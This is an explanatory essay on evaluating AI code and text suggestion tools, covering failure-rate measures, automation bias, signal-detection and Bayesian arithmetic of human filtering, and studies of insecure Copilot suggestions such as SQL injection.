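# Evaluating the safety of AI suggestion tools when a person chooses what to keep

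## How suggestion tools work and where a failure can be counted

AI suggestion tools propose code or text inside the program where a person is already working, and a suggestion enters the work only if the person accepts it. Code editors, search boxes, email programs and hospital record systems all have them. A flawed suggestion is one with a defect that matters for safety, such as a security weakness or a false medical statement. Because a person chooses which suggestions to keep, a test of the model alone does not measure what ends up in the finished work.

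### What the tools do

GitHub Copilot, which the code-hosting company GitHub released in June 2021, made the most common form of suggestion tool familiar. When a programmer types the start of a function and pauses, the editor shows a continuation in grey text at the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept it, or press Escape or keep typing to dismiss it. *Grounded Copilot* (Barke, James and Polikarpova, 2022) describes a programmer who wants to split a rule such as "AB => C" at the arrow. Copilot proposes the right command, he sees that it matches what he had in mind, and he accepts it within a fraction of a second.

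In their other example, a programmer who has never used a certain plotting library writes a comment asking for a histogram, then opens a pane with up to ten alternative pieces of code. She reads the first three, copies part of one and runs it to see whether the plot comes out right. She isn't expected to use most of the suggestions in the pane.

A next-edit suggestion proposes a change away from the cursor, based on edits the programmer has just made. *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a guide from the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code, gives the example of a programmer who turns a two-dimensional point into a three-dimensional one. After the programmer adds the new coordinate, Copilot proposes adding it to the distance calculation. Pressing Tab once jumps to the proposed edit, and pressing it again accepts the edit.

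Search completions are older and simpler. Someone types "how long to boil" and the search box offers "how long to boil eggs". According to Google, its predictions reflect real searches, adjusted for language, location and other factors.

Drafted replies are at the other end of the scale. Suppose a patient writes to her clinic to ask whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A language model drafts an answer, and the doctor corrects or replaces it, then sends the result under her own name. "Accepted" and "rejected" describe this case poorly, because the doctor may keep nine sentences out of ten and rewrite the only one that could have hurt the patient, or keep that one and rewrite the greeting.

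By late 2026, much code no longer passes through such small decisions. Agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task largely on their own, write whole changes that can span many files, and a person approves or refuses the result. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) describes a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, which the company, a maker of programming tools, ran between May and July. On average, they attributed about 47% of the previous month's code to agents alone, 38% to their own writing with some AI assistance and 27% to unaided work. (These add up to more than 100% because the averages come from the midpoints of answer bands.) The survey did not separate inline suggestions from other kinds of assistance, so it gives no figure for grey text.

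JetBrains (2026) found that Copilot adoption fell from 29% to 21% in a year. Copilot now includes chat and agents too, so the fall does not necessarily mean that people have stopped pressing Tab to accept suggestions. GitHub (2025) was still bringing next-edit suggestions to more editors in November 2025. People who work with agents also still decide what to accept, though the decision now covers a whole change rather than a line. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% said they block agents from making system changes that nobody has approved.

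### One insecure line, from generation to attack

SQL is the language programs use to send requests to a database. In an SQL injection attack, someone types SQL where a name should go, and the database runs it. This can happen when a program inserts what a user types directly into a request.

Suppose a programmer is building a shop's search page and the tool proposes this line, a simplified version of an example in MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses:

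`query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE itemname = '" + name + "'"`

A customer who types `lamp` gets lamps, but one who types `x' OR 'a'='a` gets the entire table, because the second condition is true of every row. The usual fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the customer's input to the database separately, so the input is treated as data whatever it contains.

The line first appears when the model generates it, which the model's developer can make rarer through training. The programmer's team also has some influence, because the tool uses the surrounding code as context. The Visual Studio Code guide warns that suggestions can repeat mistakes in that code, so an old file full of pasted-together queries makes another one more likely.

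The company that runs the tool can filter suggestions after the model generates them and before the user sees them. Google does this for search predictions. Its automated systems hold back predictions that are likely to break its policies, and staff remove others that get through. A code tool could drop the insecure line in the same way. The programmer can also switch suggestions off for a whole programming language. Some generated text never appears on the screen because the programmer has kept typing.

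Once a suggestion is on screen, the programmer decides whether to accept it. According to GitHub's guide, Copilot also lets people accept only the next word or line of a suggestion, so a log may record an acceptance when most of the suggestion went unused.

After accepting the suggestion, she can still edit it, but ordinary testing gives her little reason to, since the page works for lamps. MITRE notes that an innocent input, the surname O'Reilly, would expose the problem because its apostrophe breaks a query built like this. Whether a programmer finds the fault in testing can therefore depend on whether she happens to try O'Reilly or Smith.

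Whether the line stays then depends on other people too. A colleague reviewing the change may object to it, or a scanner (a program that searches code for known bad patterns) may flag it. The line may also be removed for reasons unrelated to security, such as the shop dropping the feature.

The team that ships the software has the last chance to keep the line from being released. After that, the people who run the software can only limit the damage. They can give the shop's database account only the rights it needs, or place a firewall in front of the application, which MITRE rates as moderately effective.

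Exploitation happens only if an attacker finds the vulnerable line and uses it. This stage should be counted separately because a weakness can be common without being a leading route for known attacks. SQL injection ranks second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), but MITRE (2025) does not find it among the ten leading weaknesses behind vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's possible explanations include how easily scanning tools find a weakness and how easily defenders detect an attack on it.

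### What counts as a flaw

To count flawed suggestions, researchers have to agree on what a flaw is. For code, they mostly use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains with outside contributors. Each type of weakness has a number and a description; SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Version 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The catalogue covers only types of weakness. A specific vulnerability in a product gets a CVE identifier once it becomes public, according to OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*.

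A weakness also doesn't always lead to a vulnerability. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. In the shop's query, that can happen when `name` comes from outside the program. If the program picks `name` from its own short list, a customer can't inject anything. Someone who grades a suggestion in isolation may not know where `name` comes from, and has to guess or make a rule for such cases.

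CWE doesn't apply to the doctor's draft, so researchers who study medical text have to set their own standard, for example by asking clinicians which errors could harm a patient. Two studies with different standards can report very different failure rates for the same drafts.

### The rates, by stage

Each of the usual measures belongs to a particular point on the path from generation to finished work.

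| Measure | Definition | Where it is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Per-output failure rate | Share of all suggestions produced that are flawed, whoever would or would not have accepted them | Generation |
| Acceptance rate | Share of suggestions shown that the person accepts | Acceptance |
| Per-accepted-output failure rate | Share of accepted suggestions that are flawed | Acceptance |
| Pass-through rate | Share of flawed suggestions shown that the person accepts without removing the flaw | From display to the end of editing |
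| Retention | Whether accepted text is still in the work after some time or at the end | After editing |
| Finished-work failure rate | Flaws per task, file, line or person in the completed work, whether they came from the tool or the person | Completed work, before or after release |

These measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A tool produces 200 suggestions and shows them all to one programmer; 40 are flawed, with one flaw each. She accepts 50, of which 8 are flawed, and later repairs 4 of the 8. The per-output failure rate is 20%, the acceptance rate 25%, the per-accepted-output failure rate 16% and the pass-through rate 10%. If she also writes 3 insecure lines of her own and the finished work spans ten files, it has 7 flaws, or 0.7 per file. Someone could therefore describe the tool as "20% insecure" or "10% insecure" from the same data.

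Acceptance rate and retention are the only measures in the table that require no judgement about flaws, so software can log them automatically. For the same reason, they don't measure safety unless someone also inspects what people accepted or kept.

Researchers use two methods to measure the harder numbers. The first is the planted fault, an error they deliberately put into a suggestion so that they know how many flaws each participant saw and can count how many ended up in the finished work. The second is an unassisted control group, which does the same task without the tool. Without this group, they can't tell how many of the flaws would have been there anyway, since people wrote database queries vulnerable to injection long before Copilot.

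### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount contrary information. The idea comes from aviation research. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka calls its two forms commission errors and omission errors. People make a commission error when they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence in front of them. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not point it out.

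The programmer can make both errors. She makes a commission error if she presses Tab on the pasted-together query although every other query in the project uses parameters. She may also grow used to next-edit suggestions that catch her typos and reversed conditions. She then makes an omission error if she reads past an old injectable query a few lines up because the tool proposed no change to it.

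The second kind of error is awkward to measure. The tool showed no flawed suggestion, so neither the pass-through rate nor the per-accepted-output failure rate counts the error. It appears only in the finished work, and attributing it to the tool requires a comparison with people who had no tool. Skitka made this comparison in an experiment where students flew simulated flights with or without a monitoring aid. Those with the aid missed more of the events that it failed to flag. She could not make the same comparison for commission errors, because people without an aid have no bad advice to follow.

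*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both forms in medicine too, among people who used software that warns about prescriptions. It is less clear whether fluent AI prose makes the problem worse. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, add that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

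### Whether a rejected suggestion counts

Suppose the programmer looks at the insecure line, sees the problem and presses Escape. Has the tool failed?

On one view, a tool has not failed if the person rejects its flawed suggestion, because she is part of the system and the system's output is what she accepts. A rejected line never reaches a database. Safety engineers have long analysed operators and machines together, and Bengio and colleagues list one such method, system safety analysis, among the ways to assess AI risks. The pane of ten histograms also lends this view some support. The user asked for variety and meant to discard nearly all the histograms, so counting every flaw against the tool would penalise it for doing what she wanted.

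The opposing view is that people are unreliable filters, so the tool should be judged on everything it proposes. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)* concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A programmer who accepts lines of code in a fraction of a second is unlikely to have checked them for security flaws. How well people filter suggestions also varies with the person, the deadline and the time of day, while the company that sells the tool controls only what the tool proposes. With some tools, a suggestion can do harm just by being displayed, which is why Google blocks certain predictions from appearing.

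Alberdi et al. (2009) question how this second argument describes people. They argue that calling an error "over-reliance" can misidentify its cause, and that it leads organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address every cause. If the programmer misses the injection because the end of the line ran off the edge of her screen, the display needs to change. How well people filter suggestions therefore depends partly on the tool, and a better design could improve it.

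Much of the disagreement depends on how many flawed suggestions people accept, which researchers can measure. If programmers accepted suggestions without regard to flaws, the per-output failure rate would be a fair guide to what they accept, but it would be a poor guide to the code they ship if they caught almost every flawed suggestion. Anyone who holds that only accepted output counts therefore needs evidence about the people as well as the model, gathered under conditions like those in which they will use the tool.

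## How the failure rates are related: the arithmetic of a human filter

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, connects the flaws a model produces to the flaws a person lets in. For accepted suggestions it reads:

P(flawed | accepted) = P(accepted | flawed) × P(flawed) / P(accepted)

The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the per-accepted-output failure rate. On the right, P(flawed) is the per-output failure rate and P(accepted) is the acceptance rate. P(accepted | flawed) equals the pass-through rate as long as the person repairs nothing after accepting an output. The examples below assume this and, unless otherwise noted, that the tool shows everything it produces.

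The acceptance rate is an average of two rates, one for sound suggestions and one for flawed ones, so it lies between them. A person therefore improves on the model's raw failure rate only if she accepts flawed suggestions less often than sound ones. If she accepts both at the same rate, her accepted code has the same failure rate as the model's output, no matter how many suggestions she rejects.

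### Three programmers and a thousand suggestions

Suppose a tool shows a programmer 1,000 suggestions, of which 10% are flawed. She accepts 30% of the 900 sound ones and 20% of the 100 flawed ones, so 20 of her 290 accepted suggestions are flawed, or 6.9%. A second programmer uses the same tool and also accepts 30% of the sound suggestions, but the flawed ones look more convincing to him and he accepts 40% of them. Of his 310 accepted suggestions, 40 are flawed, or 12.9%, which is higher than the 10% he would expect from picking at random.

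A third programmer has a better model, with only 5% of suggestions flawed. She trusts it more and accepts 60% of whatever it proposes.

| | First programmer | Second programmer | Third programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions per 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Total accepted | 290 | 310 | 600 |
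| Flawed suggestions among them | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Per-accepted-output failure rate | 6.9% | 12.9% | 5% |

The calculation is easier in odds. The first programmer's tool produces one flawed suggestion for every nine sound ones. She accepts flawed suggestions two-thirds as often as sound ones, so the odds that an accepted suggestion is flawed are two-thirds of 1 to 9, or 2 to 27. Only the ratio of the two acceptance rates matters here. If a programmer using the same tool accepted 3% of sound suggestions and 2% of flawed ones, she would reject nearly everything, but 6.9% of the suggestions she accepted would still be flawed.

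To make a large difference, a person has to accept flawed suggestions much less often than sound ones. To get from 10% flawed among the suggestions offered to 1% among those she keeps, the first programmer would have to accept flawed suggestions one-eleventh as often as sound ones. She currently accepts 30% of sound suggestions, so she would have to accept fewer than 3 in every 100 flawed ones.

### Why a rate and a count can point opposite ways

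Between the first programmer and the third, the per-output failure rate falls from 10% to 5% and the per-accepted-output failure rate from 6.9% to 5%. But the third programmer accepts 30 flawed suggestions, while the first accepts 20. The number of flawed suggestions accepted is the number of suggestions shown, times the share that are flawed, times the pass-through rate. The better model halves the flawed share, but the pass-through rate triples, so the number of flawed suggestions accepted rises by half. The per-accepted-output failure rate still falls because the total number of accepted suggestions more than doubles.

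More output has the same effect even if people check as well as before. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates undetected errors as the volume of output, times the error rate, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. If a tool triples the volume and halves the error rate, undetected errors go up by half. Naito's paper is theoretical and concerns fields where anyone can submit material, such as patent examination and peer review. He argues that the number of serious failures matters more than the rate in these fields. His argument is fairly strong for a shop's database, since an attacker needs only one injectable query. It is weaker where more output also means more useful work, and someone comparing two tools would want to know how much work each count covers.

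The tripled pass-through rate is invented, but there are reasons to expect some rise as models improve. One is that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that its labellers missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of cases. If halving a model's flaw rate doubled the share of flaws that people missed, just as many flaws would get past them.

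Another reason is that a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. There is evidence for this when the filter is a set of automatic tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 older models on short Python problems, using the problems' original tests as the filter and a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. The original tests let through 1.5% of the weakest model's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reported an apparently opposite result on the same problems: programs that passed were more often wrong when they came from weaker models.

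The two results are consistent. Suppose the weak model gets 10 programs in 100 right, the strong one gets 90 right, and every correct program passes. At Iyengar's rates, about 1 wrong program from the weak model passes and about 3 from the strong one. But the weak model's wrong program is one of about 11 that pass, while the strong model's three are among about 93. The stronger model therefore has the higher pass-through rate but the lower per-accepted-output failure rate. Experiments with planted faults address more directly whether people wrongly accept programs in the same way that tests do.

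The pass-through rate can also change even if the finished work stays the same. Suppose the first programmer's tool starts hiding half of the suggestions she would have rejected, including half of the flawed ones. She now sees 645 suggestions, 60 of them flawed, and accepts the same 290 as before. Her acceptance rate rises from 29% to 45% and her pass-through rate from 20% to 33%, though she has written the same code with the same 20 flaws. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, designed a filter of this kind for Copilot. They estimated from past sessions that hiding about half of the suggestions would double the acceptance rate, from 22.5% to 45.6%, though they expected 45.6% to be too high. Two pass-through rates are therefore comparable only if the tools select what to show in similar ways.

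### Spotting flaws and being willing to accept

The third programmer accepts more suggestions than the first because she is readier to accept anything and because she no longer tells flawed suggestions from sound ones. The percentages combine these two effects. Signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a framework for studying how people catch an AI system's errors.

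The theory assumes that each suggestion gives the person an impression of how sound it is. Impressions of sound and flawed suggestions follow two overlapping bell curves, and she accepts whatever falls above some threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Her bias, written c, describes where she puts the threshold. Both can be calculated from her two acceptance rates:

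d′ = z(share of sound accepted) − z(share of flawed accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of sound accepted) + z(share of flawed accepted)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell the difference at all. A positive c means she tends to reject, and a negative c means she tends to accept.

The first programmer has a d′ of 0.32 and a c of 0.68, so she is slightly better than chance at spotting flaws and rather reluctant to accept suggestions. The second has a d′ of −0.27, because flawed suggestions look better to him than sound ones. The third has a d′ of exactly 0 and a c of −0.25, so her low failure rate comes entirely from the model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting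 on the difference. By that definition, the third programmer does not rely on the model appropriately. Someone who accepts everything an accurate system suggests can get good results without telling correct advice from incorrect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes studies that report only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, because neither figure reveals a shift in the threshold.

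Suppose instead that the third programmer had kept the first one's sensitivity and only lowered her threshold until she accepted 60% of sound suggestions. She would then accept about 47% of flawed ones, or roughly 24, which is fewer than 30 but more than the first programmer's 20. Accepting suggestions more readily is enough to raise the count, even with no loss of skill.

Nor is that willingness necessarily a mistake. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, set out the standard formula for the best threshold. Applied to suggestions, a person should accept when the evidence favours "sound" over "flawed" by a factor of more than:

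(P(flawed) / P(sound)) × (cost of accepting a flaw / cost of rejecting a sound suggestion)

If accepting a flaw is 20 times as bad as rejecting a sound suggestion, the factor is about 2.2 when 10% of suggestions are flawed and about 1.1 when 5% are. A programmer whose model has the lower flaw rate is right to ask for half as much evidence. But if she has also moved from a hobby project to a payment system, where a flaw is twice as bad, she should be about as strict as before. According to Meyer and Kuchar, people in many experiments moved their thresholds too little when the odds or the consequences of errors changed.

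The closest large source of real values for the two acceptance rates is about advice on yes-or-no judgements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. These rates are close to the 30% and 20% invented for the first programmer, and give a d′ of about 0.43. The AI was wrong in about 38% of these disagreements, and about 27% of the answers people adopted were wrong, so the human filter helped modestly. A person who already has her own answer can resist the AI's more easily than one waiting for grey text to finish her line, so users of suggestion tools may filter less well than the people in these datasets.

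Berger and colleagues also give a formula for how often the person and the AI end up right together. With H for the share of correct advice people adopt when they disagree with it, and F for the share of incorrect advice, it is:

accuracy = (both right) + (person right, AI wrong) × (1 − F) + (person wrong, AI right) × H

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. If the person switches to the AI's answer 34% of the time when only the AI is right, and 20% of the time when only the person is right, the pair is right about 75% of the time. That is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Meyer and Kuchar reached a similar result for warning systems. In their model, a person and an aid help each other most when they are about equally good at spotting the problem. A person who trusts a weak aid too much can do worse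 than with no aid.

### Several candidates at once

Some tools show a list to choose from, like the pane of ten histograms. Suppose a tool shows five candidates, each with an independent 20% chance of being flawed. The chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the chance that all five are flawed is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. But a programmer who doesn't notice the flaw when choosing will still pick a flawed candidate 20% of the time, the same rate as if the tool had shown only one.

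Published scores for code models often use the first of these numbers. *SOSecure* (2025) reports "vulnerable@k", the probability that at least one of k samples is vulnerable, and "secure@k", the probability that none is. In the example, vulnerable@5 is 67% and secure@5 is 33%. Neither number measures how often a user ends up with vulnerable code, because she keeps only one candidate. Her failure rate would be 67% if she always chose a vulnerable candidate when there was one, and 0.03% if she always chose a secure one whenever one was available.

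The width of that range depends on whether the candidates tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose one request in five is hard, and each candidate has an 80% chance of being flawed on a hard request and a 5% chance on any other. The average is still 20%.

| Five candidates, 20% flawed on average | At least one flawed | All flawed | Flawed pick if choosing blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 0.03% | 20% |
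| One request in five is hard | 38% | 6.6% | 20% |
| All five always share the flaw | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, even a security expert can only reject all five suggestions. The second row is probably more realistic than the first. In Iyengar's example, a small language model solves an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If each try were equally likely to succeed on every problem, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

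Security flaws also recur. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, found that a model tends to repeat vulnerabilities even when the request is reworded or is for a different kind of application. This may not hold for every kind of flaw. Models sometimes import packages that don't exist, which an attacker can exploit by publishing a malicious package under the invented name. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that most of the packages newer models invented appeared only once, including all 21 invented JavaScript packages.

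Repeated flaws also make counting harder. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) criticises an earlier measure that removed duplicate programs before calculating the share that were secure. If a model writes one secure program and nine identical vulnerable ones, that measure gives 50% secure, but a user who picks one of the ten at random gets a secure program only 10% of the time.

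The person may not choose blindly. If each flawed candidate is twice as likely to be picked as each sound one, perhaps because the insecure version is shorter and easier to read, the failure rate in the independent case rises from 20% to 30%. If each flawed candidate is half as likely to be picked, the rate falls to 12%. A developer who trains a model on what people accept could make flawed candidates more likely to be picked.

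*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) models an algorithm that ranks a set of options and shows its top few to a person, who picks one. When the algorithm and the person are equally accurate and judge independently, showing two options gives them a better chance of ending with the best one than either would have alone. This advantage turns into a loss when the algorithm's order influences the person's own ranking. A longer list therefore helps only to the extent that the person knows something about the options that the ranking doesn't reflect.

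A programmer can also ask for new suggestions until she accepts one. On any try, the first programmer has a 27% chance of getting a sound suggestion and accepting it, and a 2% chance of getting a flawed one and accepting it. If she gives up after one try, she ends up with a flaw 2% of the time. If she keeps going, that probability rises to 6.7% after ten tries and approaches 6.9%, her per-accepted-output failure rate. Iyengar's general formula gives the same result: more tries make it more likely that she accepts something, but don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. The formula applies to one task at a time. Across a mixture of tasks, that share falls with more tries, because the model is usually wrong on the tasks that tend to need many.

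### The same flaw, shown repeatedly

A pass-through rate is the chance that a programmer accepts a flaw each time she sees it, but a tool that tends to write injectable queries will propose one whenever she needs a query. If she accepts the flaw 20% of the time, sees it ten times, and makes each decision independently, the chance that she accepts it at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. On average, she accepts it twice. To keep the chance of at least one acceptance to 10%, she would have to accept the flaw only about 1% of the time.

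*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents on long tasks and recommends measuring both the hazard per opportunity and the failure rate per task. A small hazard on each of several hundred steps can make the whole task likely to fail.

Independence also matters here, and it is doubtful when one person sees the same kind of flaw repeatedly. A programmer who knows about SQL injection will probably reject the vulnerable query every time, and one who doesn't will probably keep accepting it. If 20% of programmers always accept the flaw and the rest never do, the chance that a randomly chosen programmer accepts it at least once in ten showings is still 20%. If half of programmers accept it 5% of the time and half accept it 35% of the time, the average acceptance rate is also 20%, but the chance of at least one acceptance in ten showings is about 69%. An experiment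 would have to show each participant several flaws to distinguish these cases, because they all give the same average rate when each participant sees only one.

The multiplication can also help the programmer when several people check the same line. If she misses 20% of flaws and a colleague independently misses 20% of what reaches him, only 4% get past both. But reviewers may miss the same kinds of flaws. In Iyengar's study of eight AI judges grading answers to mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Asking a judge nine times instead of once and taking the majority verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%.

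### Severity

All of these rates count a leaked customer table and a weak default setting as one flaw each. A severity weight corrects this by multiplying each flaw by an estimate of the harm it could do. Suppose 10 of the first programmer's 100 flawed suggestions are severe, and each severe flaw counts as 20 minor ones. She accepts 20 of the 100, so her pass-through rate is 20% whichever ones she accepts. The weighted total is 20 if all the flaws she accepts are minor, but 172 if 8 of them are severe.

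This matters most for measures meant to make code safer. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026), a study of Python code written by language models, found that changing the prompt's structure moved risk between severity levels instead of lowering it. The paper notes that most earlier work reported only the total number of weaknesses, which would not reveal this shift.

Weights can also change which option looks best. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed its tests a penalty between 0 and 8. When the penalty was above 0, the best number of tries was often five or fewer, even with free computing. When it was above 1, the best number for some weak models was zero.

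Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles disagreements. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4 percentage points overall. However, when the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time, compared with 20% for people who received its advice directly. Someone who cares equally about all mistakes should therefore prefer the procedure, but it might not suit a person who mainly fears adopting the AI's errors.

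Severity weights are a matter of judgement. If one tool lets in 20 minor flaws and another lets in 5 minor flaws and 1 severe one, the second is better if a severe flaw counts as 10 minor ones and worse if it counts as 20. It makes sense to publish the number of flaws at each severity level so that readers can apply their own weights. Weighting accepted flaws also leaves out any harm from suggestions that nobody accepts.

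### What the person would have written alone

Each suggestion a programmer accepts replaces code she would otherwise have written, which might also have been flawed. Suppose each of the 1,000 suggestions is for a different piece of code, and she writes the piece herself whenever she rejects the suggestion. If 10% of her own code is flawed, she would produce 100 flaws without the tool. With it, the first programmer has 20 flaws from accepted suggestions and 71 from the 710 pieces she writes herself, for a total of 91. The third has more flaws from accepted suggestions, 30, but only 40 from her own code, so her total is lower, at 70.

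A more careful programmer, with flaws in only 2% of her own code, would produce more flaws with either tool than without one. She would produce 20 flaws alone, 34 with the first tool and 38 with the better and more trusted one. In this simple model, a tool reduces the total only if the per-accepted-output failure rate is below the person's own failure rate on the same pieces of code. Going from the first programmer's habits and tool to the third's adds 310 accepted suggestions and 10 flaws, so the change reduces the total only for someone who would have got more than 3.2% of those 310 pieces wrong.

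The model leaves out several effects. People may accept suggestions mostly for easy code, where they rarely make mistakes themselves. The tool may also change the code they write unaided. For instance, they may spend the time they save on checking, or they may make more omission errors. A comparison with an unassisted control group captures these effects too. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison in a trial with student programmers, and also traced the source of the assisted group's bugs. Only 36% were in suggestions the students had accepted, and 63% were in code they had written themselves, so a count of flawed accepted suggestions would have missed most of the bugs.

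Even a control group measures only the net effect. If people produce 29 flaws alone and 20 with a tool, the tool may have prevented 9 and caused none, or prevented all 29 and caused 20 new ones. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) formally defines errors caused by a tool as counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the tool. In the paper's tests with real human predictions, settings that made people more accurate on average could also cause more of this harm.

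Nobody can directly observe how often a tool causes a person to fail at a task they would have done correctly alone, because the same person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without help. Straitouri and colleagues estimate this harm for systems that require the user to choose from a short list of answers. They assume that shortening the list never makes the task harder if the list still contains the right answer. The harm is then the share of cases where the person was right alone and the list omits the right answer, which they can calculate without anyone using the system. This method does not apply to code completion, because a programmer can ignore the suggestion and write her own line.

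## Tests of the model alone: how often code suggestions are insecure

The per-output failure rate is the easiest rate to measure for code because it doesn't require recruiting programmers. Researchers write a set of unfinished programs, have the tool complete each one many times, and count the completions that contain a particular weakness. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind on Copilot two months after its release (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021). About 40% of the 1,689 programs they collected were vulnerable, and papers published in 2026 still cite that figure.

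### The 89 scenarios

Pearce and colleagues started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. They left out seven, mostly because those weaknesses depend on code outside a single file or on the design of a whole system. For each of the other 18, they prepared three scenarios, each a short unfinished program in Python or C. They took some from the documentation of the security scanner CodeQL and some from MITRE's examples, and wrote the rest themselves.

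Each scenario started without the weakness but was built so that a simple working completion could introduce it. In one, a web page has to remove a visitor's email address from a database, and a completion that pastes the address straight into the query is open to SQL injection. There were 54 of these scenarios, and the researchers added 17 variants of a single SQL injection prompt and 18 scenarios in Verilog, a language for designing hardware.

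The researchers asked Copilot for 25 suggestions per scenario. After they removed duplicates and programs that would not compile, about 19 were left on average. They checked each program only for the weakness its scenario was about, not for whether it did what the prompt asked. If a suggestion stopped halfway, for instance after building an unsafe query but before sending it, they counted it as safe.

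Copilot gave each suggestion a confidence score and showed the highest-scoring one by default. Pearce and colleagues assessed these top suggestions separately because novices may be more likely to accept what looks like the tool's best answer. The top suggestion was vulnerable in 35 of the 89 scenarios (39.3%), compared with 40.7% of all suggestions. Overall, choosing the suggestion with the highest confidence score was therefore barely safer than choosing one at random.

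The share of vulnerable completions varied widely by task and language. All 21 completions of a C program that lists the contents of a folder chosen by the user were vulnerable, while none of the 18 completions of a Python page that redirects visitors were. About 50% of the C programs in the main set were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python programs and 28% of the Verilog programs. A test with more C and less Verilog would have produced a higher average for the same tool.

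The 17 SQL variants show that surrounding code can greatly change how often suggestions are vulnerable. With the original prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable. When the researchers placed a secure database function above the cursor, none of 18 were, and when they made that function insecure, 17 of 18 were. That difference could not easily be chance, and it is good evidence for the Visual Studio Code guide's warning that suggestions can repeat mistakes in nearby code. Adding the words "in a secure manner" to the comment gave 10 of 25, but with so few suggestions, the increase from 6 could easily be chance.

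### Did Copilot get safer?

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python part of the test with a newer version of Copilot. They found 27.25% of suggestions vulnerable, down from 36.54%. The top suggestion was vulnerable in 5 of 29 scenarios, down from 11. (Pearce and colleagues' own figure for Python is 38.35%. The replication lists one scenario as having 1 vulnerable program out of 22, where the original has 11 out of 21.)

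One possible cause of the improvement is a filter that GitHub announced in February 2023. It uses an AI model to block common insecure patterns before the programmer sees them. The targets GitHub named are passwords and keys written directly into the code, SQL injection, and path injection, where a user-supplied file name reaches outside the folder it should stay in. If the filter explains the improvement, these weaknesses should have become rarer and others should have changed less, but the counts in the two papers only partly match that pattern.

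| Weakness | Named as a target of the filter | Vulnerable, Pearce and colleagues | Vulnerable, Majdinasab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded credentials | Yes | 23 of 65 | 0 of 47 |
| Path traversal | Yes | 12 of 30 | 3 of 25 |
| SQL injection | Yes | 33 of 57 | 23 of 52 |
| Poorly protected passwords | No | 40 of 61 | 3 of 46 |
| Loading untrusted data | No | 20 of 68 | 35 of 57 |

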